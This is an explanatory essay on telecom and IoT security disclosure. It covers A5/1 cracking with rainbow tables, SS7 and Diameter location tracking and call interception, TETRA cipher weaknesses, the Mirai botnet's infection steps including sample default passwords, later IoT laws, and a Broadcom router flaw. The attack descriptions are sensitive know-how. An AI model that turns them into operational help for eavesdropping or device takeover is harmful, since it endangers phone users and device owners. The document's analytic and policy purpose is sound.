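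A5/1 generates a stream of bits called the keystream. Where the keystream has a 1, the phone flips the corresponding bit of the message, and the mast, which generates the same keystream, flips it back. The keystream comes from three shift registers, which are rows of 19, 22 and 23 bits. When a register steps, it calculates a new bit from several of its bits, including the last one. Every bit then moves one place along, the last one drops out, and the new bit enters at the front. One bit in each register is a control bit, and in each cycle a register steps only if its control bit matches the majority of the three. The cipher then combines the last bits of the three registers into one bit of keystream.

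The cipher's registers hold a total of 64 bits, the same length as the session key. *A5/1 is in the Air* (Koch, Nettersheim and colleagues, 2025) describes how the phone loads them with the key and a frame number, then runs the cipher for 100 steps and discards the output. Anyone who learns the contents of the registers at a given moment can run the cipher backward to recover the key and decrypt the whole call.

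GSM also exposes part of the keystream because it pads short messages with a fixed pattern. In the first encrypted message a phone sends, this padding usually makes up 144 of the 265 bits. An eavesdropper who compares the known padding with the recorded signal gets the keystream for those bits.

### Trading storage for time

An eavesdropper with 64 bits of keystream could in principle look up the register contents in a code book. The book would need an entry for each of the 2⁶⁴ possible states, and at eight bytes each these would fill about 150 million terabytes. Nohl (2010) estimated in *Breaking GSM phone privacy* that computing the book on one PC would take more than 100,000 years.

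A precomputed table stores a small part of the book and recalculates the rest when needed:

1. Start with any state, calculate the 64 bits of keystream it produces, and treat those bits as the next state. Repeat this many thousands of times, but save only the first and last states of the chain.
2. To crack a call, extend a chain from the intercepted keystream in the same way until it reaches a saved last state.
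3. Go back to the first state of that saved chain and recalculate it until the intercepted keystream appears. The state just before it is the one the phone was in.

Longer chains need less storage but more calculation for each lookup. They also tend to merge, since two chains that reach the same state are identical from there on and so repeat the same states. Rainbow tables reduce this by changing the calculation slightly from one stage to the next, so that chains merge only if they meet at the same stage. Karsten Nohl's team used rainbow tables and checked the slow hard disk only when a chain reached a value ending in 15 zeros. A5/1 itself made the search easier, because only about 15 percent of the states are still possible after the 100 discarded steps.

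Academics had been publishing attacks on A5/1 since 1997. *Breaking GSM with rainbow Tables* (Meyer, 2010) reports that in 2008 two engineers at Pico Computing said they could break it in 30 seconds with $200,000 of hardware and precomputed tables. They never released the tables. In *Subverting the security base of GSM*, Nohl and Krißler (2009) claimed that many intelligence agencies already had the means to crack A5/1, and announced plans for a public exploit. Volunteers could compute tables for it on their graphics cards and share them over the internet.

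Stevenson (2010), who helped to develop the tables, reported in *GSM eavesdropping* that four computers generated them in about four weeks, using 850 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The team released them in July 2010 with a lookup program called Kraken. The tables took up 1.7 terabytes, covered about 22 percent of the possible keys, and let an ordinary PC find a covered key in one to four minutes. A call contains many predictable messages, so an attacker can try several samples of keystream. If each of ten samples has an independent 22 percent chance of success, at least one will succeed 92 percent of the time.

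### "Theoretically possible but practically unlikely"

Nohl said he wanted to push operators to adopt better security, according to eWEEK's *Mobile phone encryption crack downplayed by GSMA*. Dark Reading's *Hacker Breaks GSM Mobile Phone Code* reports that eavesdropping had previously required equipment worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, which mostly limited it to governments, and that Nohl put the new cost at about $30,000.

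The GSM Association (GSMA), the operators' trade body, called the attack "theoretically possible but practically unlikely", according to Techdirt's *GSM Encryption Cracked… GSMA's First Response?* (2009). The GSMA argued that a hacker would still have to pick one call out of the radio traffic and record it, and that the team had underestimated how hard that was.

At first the GSMA had a good point. In most networks a call jumps to a new frequency after every burst, which lasts about half a millisecond, and one wrong bit in the recording makes the lookup fail. Van den Broek tried the available equipment and concluded that nobody had yet used the public tools to capture and decrypt a real conversation. But the tools lacked only radio software, which volunteers could write. In December 2010 Nohl and Sylvain Munaut demonstrated the whole attack at a conference in Berlin, using a laptop and a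 few cheap Motorola phones running modified software.

### How fast the networks changed

A5/3, a stronger cipher, had been public from the start, and the GSMA had recommended it since 2004, but by the end of 2009 apparently only one small operator in the world had switched. Another fix, from 2008, replaced the fixed padding with random bits. Nohl estimated that each random byte would make the attack about a hundred times harder, but phones already in use could not receive the change.

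A5/3 did not completely fix the problem either. GSM uses the same session key whichever cipher the network picks, and a 2G phone does not check that a mast is genuine. An attacker could record a call encrypted with A5/3, then set up a fake mast that made the phone reuse the key with a weaker cipher.

Between December 2024 and March 2025, Koch and colleagues measured which ciphers Germany's three largest operators were using. They put inexpensive radio receivers at ten places in and around Bonn and collected 565,115 of the messages that masts send to phones to set the cipher. A5/4, in the last column, is a newer cipher.

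| Operator | A5/1 | A5/3 | A5/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.1% | 55.8% | 28.1% |
| B | 53.8% | 46.2% | none seen |
| C | about 3% | 55.1% | 41.8% |

Almost fifteen years after the tables came out, one of the three operators was still using the broken cipher for more than half of its 2G connections. Old phones and machines that support nothing better may account for some of this, and measurements around one city can't be generalized to the whole country. But the operators serve the same area and differ greatly in how often they use the cipher, so some of the difference probably comes from their choices. Koch and colleagues also cite a survey of Estonia, where two of the three operators used only A5/1.

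Switching 2G off would end the problem, and some American operators have done so or begun to. German operators shut down 3G in 2021 but kept 2G, which still serves older phones, smart meters and places with no newer coverage. Keeping 2G also puts people with modern phones at risk, because an attacker can try to force their phones down to it. Since 2021 Android has let owners turn 2G off on phones that support the setting. This is one of the few remedies owners can apply alone, though they lose service wherever 2G is the only signal.

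### Why any operator can ask where a phone is

Signaling System 7 (SS7) dates from the 1970s. It carries the messages that operators exchange to set up calls, deliver texts and keep track of customers who travel.

Suppose a customer of a Berlin operator is visiting Madrid, and a friend in Canada sends her a text. The Canadian operator asks the Berlin operator how to reach her. The Berlin operator looks her up in its register and replies with her subscriber identity, a number stored on her SIM card, and the address of the Spanish switch that is serving her. The Canadian operator then sends the text to that switch. Any operator in the world may have a customer who wants to text her, so the Berlin operator has to answer requests from operators it doesn't know.

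In *Bad Connection*, a study from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, Miller and Lange (2026) explain that the SS7 protocols have no way to authenticate a sender, detect changes to a message or encrypt it. The designers assumed that only a small group of telephone companies that trusted one another would use them. Today companies that send bulk texts or look up numbers for businesses are also connected, and their customers can reach the network through them.

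SS7's successor, Diameter, carries the same kind of traffic for 4G and most 5G roaming. It supports encryption and authentication between operators, but according to Miller and Lange, operators have largely failed to turn these protections on and still rely on mutual trust.

### Tracking, interception and theft

Tobias Engel, a German researcher, showed at a Berlin hacker conference in December 2008 that someone with SS7 access could use a phone number to find which switch was serving the phone, and so roughly what city or region it was in. He used the query that networks send before delivering a text message.

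In December 2014, Engel presented a more precise method. Some operators had blocked direct requests for a customer's location, but an attacker could still get the subscriber identity and the switch's address through the query used to deliver text messages, then query the switch directly. The switch returned the identifier of the radio cell, which in a city can narrow the search to a few streets. Engel also showed how to alter the switch's records so that it contacted the attacker before connecting a call. The attacker could then route the call through a recorder to the person dialed.

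Nohl spoke at the same conference about 3G, which had better encryption than GSM. His attack was to record an encrypted call from nearby and use SS7 to request the session key from the victim's network. Networks answered such requests because they need to pass keys to each other when a customer moves between them. Deutsche Telekom's *DT protects mobile network* (2014) says the company had blocked these requests on its own network, and calls such measures by individual operators "nothing more than a bandage" until the whole industry acts.

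In 2017 O2-Telefónica confirmed that thieves had used the same weakness in SS7 to drain German customers' bank accounts, according to IT Brew's *CISA official warns US telecom networks are vulnerable to spying* (2024). The thieves already had the victims' banking passwords. They used SS7 to divert the texts containing the banks' one-time codes for approving transfers, then approved the transfers themselves.

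The banks could have prevented this without the telephone industry's help by sending the codes through an app or giving customers a code generator, and they had more than two years after the 2014 talks to do so. Publication can help people outside an industry stop relying on it, but only if they realize the warning concerns them, and a bank may not realize that a talk about telephone signaling does.

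### Filters at the border

An operator can protect its customers to some extent by filtering what arrives from other networks. The GSMA's guidance sorts the risky messages by how hard they are to judge:

- Some should never come from another operator, so a filter can block them all.
- Some are legitimate only from the home network of a visiting customer. The filter has to compare the sender with the customer's subscriber identity.
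- Some are legitimate from a foreign network that one of the operator's own customers is visiting. The filter has to judge whether the customer could really be there. If her phone was in Berlin ten minutes ago, a message placing her in Cambodia is false.

Home routing deals with the text query. The home network accepts the text and forwards it itself instead of giving the sender the customer's location, so an outsider never learns the subscriber identity or the switch's address. Deutsche Telekom had introduced home routing by the end of 2014.

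Outsiders cannot easily measure the uptake because operators rarely disclose what they filter. Miller and Lange cite industry surveys that found slow deployment and limited protection against attackers who combine 3G and 4G. Many phones register on both kinds of network at once, so an attacker whose Diameter query fails can try the same target over SS7. An operator with a filter for each protocol may still miss an attack that alternates between them.

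### Leased addresses

The attack that Miller and Lange reconstruct in most detail began on November 25, 2024, with the query that Engel had demonstrated in 2008. The target was a company executive whose Middle Eastern operator classed him or her as a "VVIP" customer. The first messages came from a Cambodian operator's address, and more followed from several other countries. A second campaign used a text message containing hidden SIM card commands that tried to make the phone report its location.

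National regulators allocate SS7 addresses, called Global Titles, to operators. Operators can lease them to other companies, whose messages then appear to come from the operator. Commsrisk reports that more than 1,700 attacks came from a single Global Title of the Swedish company Telenabler between October 2023 and April 2025, and that over 92 percent of the address's traffic was linked to location tracking.

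Operators tell one another which carriers they use to send international signaling, so a simple check of each message's carrier against those declared could have raised suspicions about some of the 2024 messages. Miller and Lange list ten combinations of attacking address and carrier, and in five the messages had entered through a carrier the operator had not declared. They say operators seldom enforce such checks. They could not identify the surveillance companies or their clients, and they caution that an operator whose address appears in an attack may not have taken part.

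In April 2026 the British regulator Ofcom said it had banned the leasing of Global Titles, according to CNA's *UK regulator closes loophole that allowed rogue companies to track phone users*. The ban removes a cheap way into phone networks, but a surveillance company can still lease an address in another country. Commsrisk complains that no other country has copied the British restrictions and that the GSMA's voluntary code on leasing still had no meaningful signatories two years after publication. Global Titles are also SS7 addresses, and much of the tracking in the Citizen Lab study used Diameter, which identifies networks by host names instead.

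### The report that CISA withheld

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked operators in 2024 what they had done to prevent tracking through SS7 and Diameter. Kevin Briggs, CISA's senior adviser for telecommunications, warned about spying in his response. CISA had commissioned an unclassified report on the subject in 2022 but had not published it.

EPIC (2024), a privacy group in Washington, requested the report under freedom of information law that March and sued for it in 2025. CISA said in July 2025 that it intended to release the document, according to Communications Daily's *CISA Plans to Release 2022 Report on US Telecom Vulnerabilities* (2025). Senator Ron Wyden was holding up the confirmation of the agency's next director at the time. EPIC published a redacted copy on November 19, 2026. The report describes American telecommunications as in a "perilous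 and untenable situation" and says few people understand that attackers can compromise the networks from anywhere in the world, according to CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*.

Salt Typhoon was a Chinese-linked spying campaign that targeted nine American telecommunications companies in 2024. Wyden says that if CISA had published the report in 2022, Congress could have imposed security standards in time to prevent it. That is doubtful, because Congress could already have read about SS7's flaws in the newspapers for years. Rules on signaling alone would also probably not have stopped hackers who broke into the companies' own equipment, though broader rules might have.

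Senator Ron Wyden makes a better argument in a letter he sent with Senator Mark Warner. According to *Wyden, Warner Demand Release of CISA Report*, from Wyden's office, the senators said that secrecy was holding back a public debate about how to secure the networks. Withholding the report kept voters and many lawmakers from reading the government's own evidence, but it hid little from surveillance companies, which already knew how to abuse SS7. The senators also asked the administration to encourage the FCC to keep its mandatory minimum security standards for operators. The FCC withdrew the ruling behind those standards in November 2025.

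### TETRA: a secret cipher with a shortened key

Police forces in most of Europe, and many railways, ports and power companies, use TETRA, a digital radio standard. The European standards body ETSI published it in 1995 but kept its ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, secret. Manufacturers saw the ciphers under confidentiality agreements, and buyers had to trust that they were secure.

In July 2023 the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue published five flaws in TETRA, after extracting the ciphers from a Motorola radio. The worst was in TEA1, which ETSI intended for commercial users and for export. The cipher reduced its nominal 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it, which left about 4.3 billion possible keys, few enough for an ordinary computer to search in minutes. The researchers called this a backdoor. ETSI rejected the word and said that export controls had determined the cipher's strength. Both accounts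 can be true, and in either case a power company that thought it had bought 80-bit encryption was getting 32-bit encryption.

Another flaw affected all four ciphers. A TETRA radio uses the network's time to generate its keystream, and it accepts the time from the mast without checking it. An attacker can broadcast a false time to make a radio repeat an earlier keystream, then use that keystream to decrypt the traffic it protected. New firmware could address this flaw, but for TEA1, owners had to switch to another cipher or add end-to-end encryption.

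Midnight Blue had told the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre in December 2021, and the embargo lasted about nineteen months, nearly three times as long as Spectre's. The time was spent finding and warning police forces, ministries and companies in many countries, which had no common supplier. The delay was useful because a police force usually controls its whole network and can plan a change of cipher. ETSI released new ciphers in the meantime, and after publication it decided to make all of them public.

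The second layer of encryption also had flaws. In August 2025 Midnight Blue reported that one product, from the manufacturer Sepura, cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits. Searching 56 bits takes far more computing power than searching 32, but a well-funded eavesdropper can do it. The team also found ways to insert false voice traffic, and reported that the fix for the false-time flaw did not work. The product's design was not public either, so owners who had followed the 2023 advice again could not check what they were buying.

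Secrecy kept outsiders from examining the TETRA ciphers for 28 years. It may have protected some users from attackers who lacked the resources to reverse-engineer them, but it also kept a deliberately weakened cipher on sale throughout. Once the flaw was public, ETSI responded fairly quickly. SS7's specifications were publicly available, and Engel described the consequences in 2008, yet an attack sixteen years later still used the same query. Publication gave TETRA users information they had lacked, whereas operators already knew about SS7 but didn't have a good enough reason to pay for the remedy.

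### Who pays, and who benefits

Replacing A5/1 benefits an operator's own customers, but operators were slow to do it, probably because customers cannot see which cipher a phone is using and so do not choose an operator based on it. Border filters also mainly protect an operator's own customers, which may be why the larger operators began installing them after 2014.

The remaining SS7 fixes mostly protect other operators' customers. An operator that refuses to lease its Global Titles gives up income to protect subscribers in other countries, who will never know about it. An operator that turns on authentication gains almost nothing until its partners do the same, because it must either keep accepting their unauthenticated messages or cut off its own customers when they travel.

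Keeping surveillance companies out of most networks does not help much, because an attacker needs only one way in. If each of a thousand operators independently has a 99 percent chance of keeping them out, the probability that all thousand succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Some networks will therefore always be open to abuse, so operators still have to screen messages from trusted partners.

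Publishing the flaw again does little to change these incentives. Naming the addresses, carriers and operators behind particular attacks may do more, because a partner can block a named address the same day and a regulator can ask its owner who was using it. Miller and Lange could name them only because companies that run signaling filters gave them data from inside a network that outside researchers can rarely see.

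## Mirai: insecure consumer devices and the laws that followed

In 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers, and criminals used them to knock websites offline. Many of the devices could not be patched, and their makers and owners had little reason to want a fix because the attacks harmed other people. The owners also had no dealings with the websites, unlike telephone operators, who know one another and can refuse messages from a partner that lets abuse through. Governments eventually set minimum security rules, starting with California in 2018.

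### How Mirai spread

Mirai turned the devices into a botnet, a group of infected machines that one operator controls. Its operators used the botnet for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send a target so much traffic that ordinary visitors can't get through.

Mirai got in through Telnet, an old protocol for typing commands to a machine over a network. Manufacturers had left Telnet switched on in many products and given every unit the same password. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, describe how an infection spread:

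1. An infected device probed random internet addresses for machines that answered on Telnet.
2. When it found one, it tried ten logins chosen at random from a list of 62. The passwords included "123456", "admin" and "xc3511", which opened a type of Chinese video recorder.
3. If a login worked, the device sent the address and the login to a server that the attackers ran.
4. A separate program logged in, worked out what kind of processor the new victim had and installed a matching copy of Mirai.
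5. The new copy shut down Telnet and any rival malware, then began probing for more victims while it waited for orders.

If Mirai picked evenly from its list of 62 logins, a device that used one of them had about a one in six chance of infection each time an infected machine found it, and an exposed device was found many times. Mirai ran only in memory, so restarting a device removed it. But the password stayed the same, so the next infected machine to find the device could take it over again.

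### Devices that owners could not repair

Changing the password, the obvious advice, often did not help. Robert Graham of Errata Security (2018) pointed out that most of the vulnerable devices made the owner choose a new password for the web page that controlled them. But Telnet had a separate login, which the owner might never have heard of, and its password stayed the same. On some devices this password was fixed in the firmware, and the owner could neither change it nor turn Telnet off.

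Those devices needed new firmware, and many could not download it themselves. Constellation Research's *Political Squabbling Puts the Brakes on U.S. IoT Security Reform* quotes Schneier's testimony to Congress in November 2016 that there was no way to patch the cameras and recorders, which would stay online "for years if not decades". He slightly overstated the problem, since some makers did offer new firmware, but owners had to hear about it, find the right file and install it by hand.

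It was also hard to find out who was responsible for the software. *Support for SB-327 Information Privacy*, a 2017 letter from the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, repeated Schneier's point that companies often build such devices offshore and others rebrand and resell them cheaply. The company named on the box might not have written the software or be able to change it.

All of this was already known. In 2012 an anonymous researcher used factory passwords to build the Carna botnet from about 420,000 devices, then used it to survey the internet and published the results. Four years later, Mirai infected a similar number of devices in much the same way.

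### Counting the botnet

Antonakakis and colleagues tracked Mirai until the end of February 2017, mainly with a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses that they monitored for unsolicited traffic. A quirk in Mirai's code made its probes easy to recognize. Each request to open a connection carries a 32-bit number that is normally random, but Mirai set it to the address it was probing. The team recorded 116.2 billion packets with this match and would have expected about 86 by chance.

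The probes came from 55.4 million addresses. Home devices often change address, however, so the team instead counted the machines that were scanning at the start of each hour:

| Time | Infected devices |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2016, after one minute | 834 |
| After 10 minutes | 11,000 |
| After 20 hours | 64,500 |
| September 2016 | 200,000–300,000 |
| End of November 2016 | 600,000 |
| End of February 2017 | about 100,000 |

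The November peak came from a variant that also exploited a flaw in the remote management of home routers. The variant caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom, which automatically sent a fix to its customers' routers. Owners had to do little more than restart them. Infections soon fell, probably because of the fix.

The cameras had no such channel, but some internet providers seem to have protected them another way. Telefónica Colombia had more infected devices than any other network in September, and by February that number had fallen by 98.5 percent. Antonakakis and colleagues took drops like this as a sign that the providers had acted. A provider can block Telnet connections from outside its network without touching the camera, finding its maker or relying on its owner. This may be the most useful thing anyone can do for a device that nobody can patch.

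### Krebs, OVH and Dyn

On September 21, 2016, Mirai attacked the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime. The traffic reached 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average for earlier attacks on his site. Akamai, which had been protecting the site for free, recorded a sample of 12,847 addresses used in the attack, and 96.4 percent of them matched machines that the telescope had detected scanning. Akamai then stopped protecting the site, and Google took over.

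The French hosting company OVH suffered an even larger attack the same week. Secplicity, a security company's blog, puts it at over 1 terabit (1,000 gigabits) per second, while eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* puts it at nearly 1 terabit per second.

The attack on Dyn on October 21 affected far more people. Dyn ran part of the system that turns a website's name into a numerical address, so browsers could not find many of its customers' sites, including Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Dyn said it could not verify widely reported claims that the attack traffic reached 1.2 terabits per second. Only 71 percent of the attacking addresses matched Mirai scanners, so other machines may also have taken part.

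Much of the disruption may have been accidental. The botnet first attacked Dyn servers that resolved domain names for Sony's PlayStation Network, and it attacked other gaming services the same day. Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that the attackers were probably targeting the gaming services.

### The authors publish their code

On September 30, nine days after the attack on Krebs, someone calling himself Anna-senpai posted Mirai's source code on HackForums, a website popular with amateur hackers. He wrote that he had made his money and that the botnet was attracting too much attention, according to Help Net Security's *Leaked*. He also claimed he had usually controlled up to 380,000 devices through Telnet, more than the telescope showed. Three young Americans pleaded guilty in 2017 to creating Mirai. One of them, Paras Jha, had posted the code so that the police could not treat a copy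 on his computer as proof that he had written it.

The release of Mirai's source code was full disclosure without any protective purpose. KrebsOnSecurity's *Source Code for IoT Botnet 'Mirai' Released* (2016) predicted that many new botnets would follow, and they did. Over the next few months, Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, though they could not prove that each had a different operator. From November to February, they collected 48 new lists of usernames and passwords. Some operators attacked one another's servers.

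The release of the code does not seem to have increased the number of infected devices by itself. The new operators mostly competed for the same cameras and recorders until the attack on routers two months later, when the number jumped. But the release did let more people direct attacks. The botnet that struck Dyn three weeks after the release was not the one that had attacked Krebs and OVH, and in 2020 someone who had been a minor at the time pleaded guilty in the United States to taking part in the Dyn attack. There is strong evidence that attackers used Mirai's published code, whereas there was little such evidence for Basecamp and checkm8.

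Defenders benefited less from the release of the code, because security companies already had samples of the program. Before the release, Akamai had worked out how infected devices communicated with their controllers and could pose as an infected device to record the orders. The code did help Antonakakis and colleagues design their measurements, and its release let anyone read the password list and see which manufacturers were at fault.

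### Who bears the cost

Peterson hoped that the Basecamp exploits would frighten plant owners into demanding better controllers. That could work in principle, because an attack on a controller harms the plant that uses it. But an infected camera keeps working for its owner. If the attack on Krebs was split equally among 200,000 devices, each sent about 3 megabits per second, roughly enough to stream one video, and many owners would not have noticed.

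Schneier (2016) told Congress that neither buyers nor sellers cared about fixing the devices, because the insecurity mostly affected other people. He called this insecurity "a form of invisible pollution". Kevin Fu, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, made the same point about manufacturers at the hearing. A company lost almost nothing by selling an insecure product and gained nothing by selling a secure one, according to Schneier on Security's *Security Experts Call For Regulation On IoT Cybersecurity* (2016).

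Assemblymember Irwin's office (2018) noted that owners do pay for the devices and electricity that attackers use. But a few cents of electricity will not persuade anyone to replace a camera. Publicity therefore had little effect on buyers or sellers, though it did briefly embarrass a company whose name became known.

Xiongmai, a company in Hangzhou, made circuit boards and software for other brands' cameras and recorders. Days after the attack on Dyn, it announced a US recall of up to 10,000 webcams, Reuters reported. The security firm Flashpoint had counted more than 500,000 vulnerable devices online that used Xiongmai's software. A recall also depends on owners recognizing the product, and few would have known who made the circuit board. In 2018 another security firm, SEC Consult, found that Xiongmai's devices, sold under more than 100 brand names, still came with an administrator account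 with no password.

Some people broke into vulnerable devices to secure or disable them. A program called Hajime, which appeared in October 2016, got in with factory passwords and then closed the ports that Mirai used. It displayed a message saying that its author was "just a white hat, securing some systems". Like Mirai, it disappeared when the device restarted. BrickerBot, which researchers discovered in 2017, got in the same way but overwrote the device's storage, so the device stopped working. Its author claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices, but nobody has confirmed that figure.

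BrickerBot did make owners suffer for their devices' insecurity, but they had usually done nothing worse than buy a cheap camera, and they might have been relying on it. Some owners lost their internet connection because the device was a router. The manufacturer lost nothing and might even sell a replacement.

### California's password law

California's governor signed SB-327 on September 28, 2018, and it took effect on January 1, 2020. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018) requires the maker of a connected device to give it "a reasonable security feature or features" suited to the device's function and the information it handles. A login that works from outside the local network counts as reasonable if the factory password is different on every unit, or if the device makes the user create a new login before using it for the first time.

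The bill's supporters mentioned Mirai, although its text does not. The Center for Democracy & Technology cited the 2016 attacks in its letter to the bill's author. Jacqui Irwin, who wrote an identical bill, said recent large attacks through default passwords had shown the need for unique logins, according to Techwire. In *California Sets the Standard With a New IoT Law* (2018), the law firm Orrick wrote that the password rule probably stemmed in part from Mirai.

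Shortly before the bill became law, Graham objected that it would not have stopped Mirai, since most of the infected devices already met its password rule on their web pages. A court might find that these devices broke the rule, because someone could log in through Telnet without creating a new password. But the rule does not explicitly cover every login on a device, and a manufacturer could argue that one compliant login is enough.

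The law's definition of a manufacturer leaves another gap by excluding companies that only buy a finished device and put their own brand on it. For a rebranded camera, the duty falls on the original maker, which may have no presence in California. Only public lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can enforce the law, so a website that loses business in an attack cannot use it to sue the manufacturer.

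SB-327 also has no provision on updates. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2392* (2022), an analysis of a later bill, acknowledged that people find many vulnerabilities only after a device is on sale. That bill let manufacturers comply through a security label based on federal criteria, which include a secure way to update the software. The option is now law, but manufacturers can still choose the older route. Neither route requires anyone to repair or recall a device sold before 2020.

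### The British and European laws

The United Kingdom's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act became law in December 2022, and its security rules took effect on April 29, 2024. They require three things of consumer products that can connect to a network:

- Each unit must have its own password, or the user must set one. Manufacturers cannot use simple sequences or passwords that are easy to guess from public information.
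- The manufacturer must publish a contact for reporting security problems and acknowledge the reports it receives.
- The manufacturer must state how long it will provide security updates, with an end date.

The password rule covers a product's hardware and preinstalled software, so it appears to apply to a Telnet login as well as a web login. Importers and shops have duties too, and a shop must not sell a product that it knows does not comply. The regulator can therefore act against a local company when the maker is abroad. Fines can reach £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

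When the rules took effect, the government cited the 2016 Mirai attack as an example of what they were meant to prevent. But the act sets no minimum period for updates. A manufacturer can comply by announcing a short period, which informs buyers who read the notice but does not protect websites that the device is later used to attack.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and the products must be able to receive security updates. Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. A company that sells someone else's device under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, which closes the gap in California's definition.

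An earlier duty began on September 11, 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours and give more detail within 72 hours. It must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. If neither ever becomes available, the 14-day deadline never starts, but the manufacturer must still send the first two notices and tell users.

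| Law | Applies from | Security updates | Devices already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB-327 | January 1, 2020 | No duty | Not covered |
| UK act | April 29, 2024 | Publish an end date, with no minimum period | Not covered |
| EU act | December 11, 2027; reporting from September 11, 2026 | Normally at least five years | Reporting duty only |

The EU's reporting duty is the only one of these rules that applies to products sold before the rule began. It does not require manufacturers to repair those products, but owners could at least learn through it that attackers are using a flaw. Many manufacturers, however, do not know who bought their products. Antonakakis and colleagues noted in 2017 that companies had no established way to reach the owners of such devices, and proposed that buyers register an email address.

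Mirai's influence on the European act is harder to trace. When the European Commission proposed the act in 2022, its examples included WannaCry, a 2017 attack that encrypted files on Windows computers. The act covers nearly all software and connected hardware, so Mirai was at most one of several reasons for it.

### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

Botnets have grown despite these measures, which suggests that the measures have not made the world's devices safer. Aisuru and its offshoot Kimwolf were behind an attack that peaked at 31.4 terabits per second, about 50 times the attack on Krebs, and lasted 35 seconds. The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026) dates it to November 2025, while Techzine's *Aisuru botnet breaks DDoS record with 31.4 Tbps attack* gives December 19. The botnet had infected more than two million Android devices, mostly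 off-brand televisions. Even if all of them took part, each would have had to send about 16 megabits per second, so faster home connections probably account for some of the increase since 2016.

Estimates of the number of infected devices vary widely. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) puts Aisuru and Kimwolf at one to four million devices. The security company Qrator Labs says the largest botnet it tracks grew from 1.33 million to 13.5 million devices in about a year, according to TechRadar's *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks*. The 13.5 million figure could be far too high if it counts every address seen over time. The Mirai telescope recorded 55.4 million addresses for a botnet that never had more than about 600,000 devices active at once.

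It is too early to call the laws a failure. The main European duties have not yet taken effect, and people keep cameras, televisions and routers for years, often after the maker has stopped supporting them. Many infected devices are also in countries that none of the three laws covers. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, found that Bangladesh, Ecuador and Indonesia were the largest sources of attacks at the end of 2025. Botnets might be even larger without the laws, but nobody has measured the laws' effect on their size.

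Attackers have also moved beyond the weakness that California singled out. Aisuru exploits outdated firmware as well as weak passwords, according to TechRadar's *The biggest DDoS attack ever has been detected*. Kimwolf often reaches devices through residential proxy networks, which send strangers' traffic through home internet connections, sometimes without the owner's knowledge. From inside the home network, it can attack a television that is not directly exposed to the internet. California's password clause covers only logins from outside the local network, so only the vaguer duty of "reasonable" security would apply to such a television.

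In March 2026 US authorities and their foreign partners seized servers and domains that controlled Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets. A seizure temporarily stops operators from controlling the infected devices but leaves those devices as easy to infect as before. *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic* (Tarre, 2026) reported in July that Aisuru accounted for about a third of the attack traffic on the carrier Arelion's backbone network, though some of that traffic may predate the seizure.

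Cloudflare blocked the record attack automatically, and few people outside the company would have noticed it. Defenses like this have probably prevented many outages on the scale of Dyn's, but potential victims pay for them, and the companies that sold the televisions still contribute nothing.

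## Software and devices the maker has stopped supporting

On October 16, 2026, the Belgian researcher Quentin Kaiser publicly disclosed a flaw in Wi-Fi software that the chip company Broadcom had supplied to router makers since at least 2010. The flaw lets someone within radio range take over a router without knowing its password. Broadcom regards the software as obsolete, but internet providers still have large numbers of routers running it in customers' homes. The laws that followed Mirai do not require anyone to repair them.

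### A flaw in the pairing code

Wi-Fi Protected Setup (WPS) connects a new device to a router at the press of a button, so nobody has to type the password. Long WPS messages arrive in pieces. TechRadar's *A 16-year-old bug could be putting millions of routers at risk* explains that Broadcom's program joined the pieces without checking that the result would fit in the memory set aside for it. An attacker who sends too much can run code on the router and read its memory. The router processes these messages before any pairing is complete, so the attacker doesn't need anyone to press the button.

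*One Parser, Two Bugs, Many Routers* (Kaiser, 2026) describes two demonstrations. On a router from Orange Belgium, Kaiser's code found the Wi-Fi password and sent it to him over the air, and he used it to join the network. On a router from Proximus, he opened a command line that ran entirely over Wi-Fi. He says the attack works over long distances but has not published a figure.

Broadcom's remedy was to replace the old program with hostapd, which is open source. Routers with the BCM3380, BCM3383 or BCM33834 chip run a small operating system called eCos and cannot switch to hostapd, so Kaiser calls the flaw a definite forever day on them. Routers with the BCM3390 or a chip from the BCM65xx or BCM68xx families run Linux. Manufacturers can move those to hostapd, but each has to do the work for its own products, some of which it stopped supporting years ago.

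Kaiser and a friend estimated the number of affected routers in Belgium from the regulator's data and the providers' public statements:

| Provider | Subscribers | Affected routers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Proximus | 2,318,000 | 850,000 |
| VOO | about 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Orange Belgium | about 547,000 | 210,000 |
| Telenet | about 1,758,000 | unknown |

The total is just over 1.5 million, or about three in ten of these providers' subscribers. Kaiser calls it "napkin math" and has medium confidence in it. The estimate does not separate the routers that could still get a fix from those that could not.

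### Ninety days

Kaiser reported the flaw in the eCos chips to Broadcom on July 18, with a 90-day deadline. He reported the Linux chips on July 27. Broadcom answered the next day that a patch was available and that manufacturers of affected devices should contact it. By his account, the company had known about the flaw since 2018 and had also heard about it from others. It had issued a patch that year, which Kaiser says was incomplete and released silently. Broadcom said it had notified manufacturers through its customer portal, but would not show him the notice.

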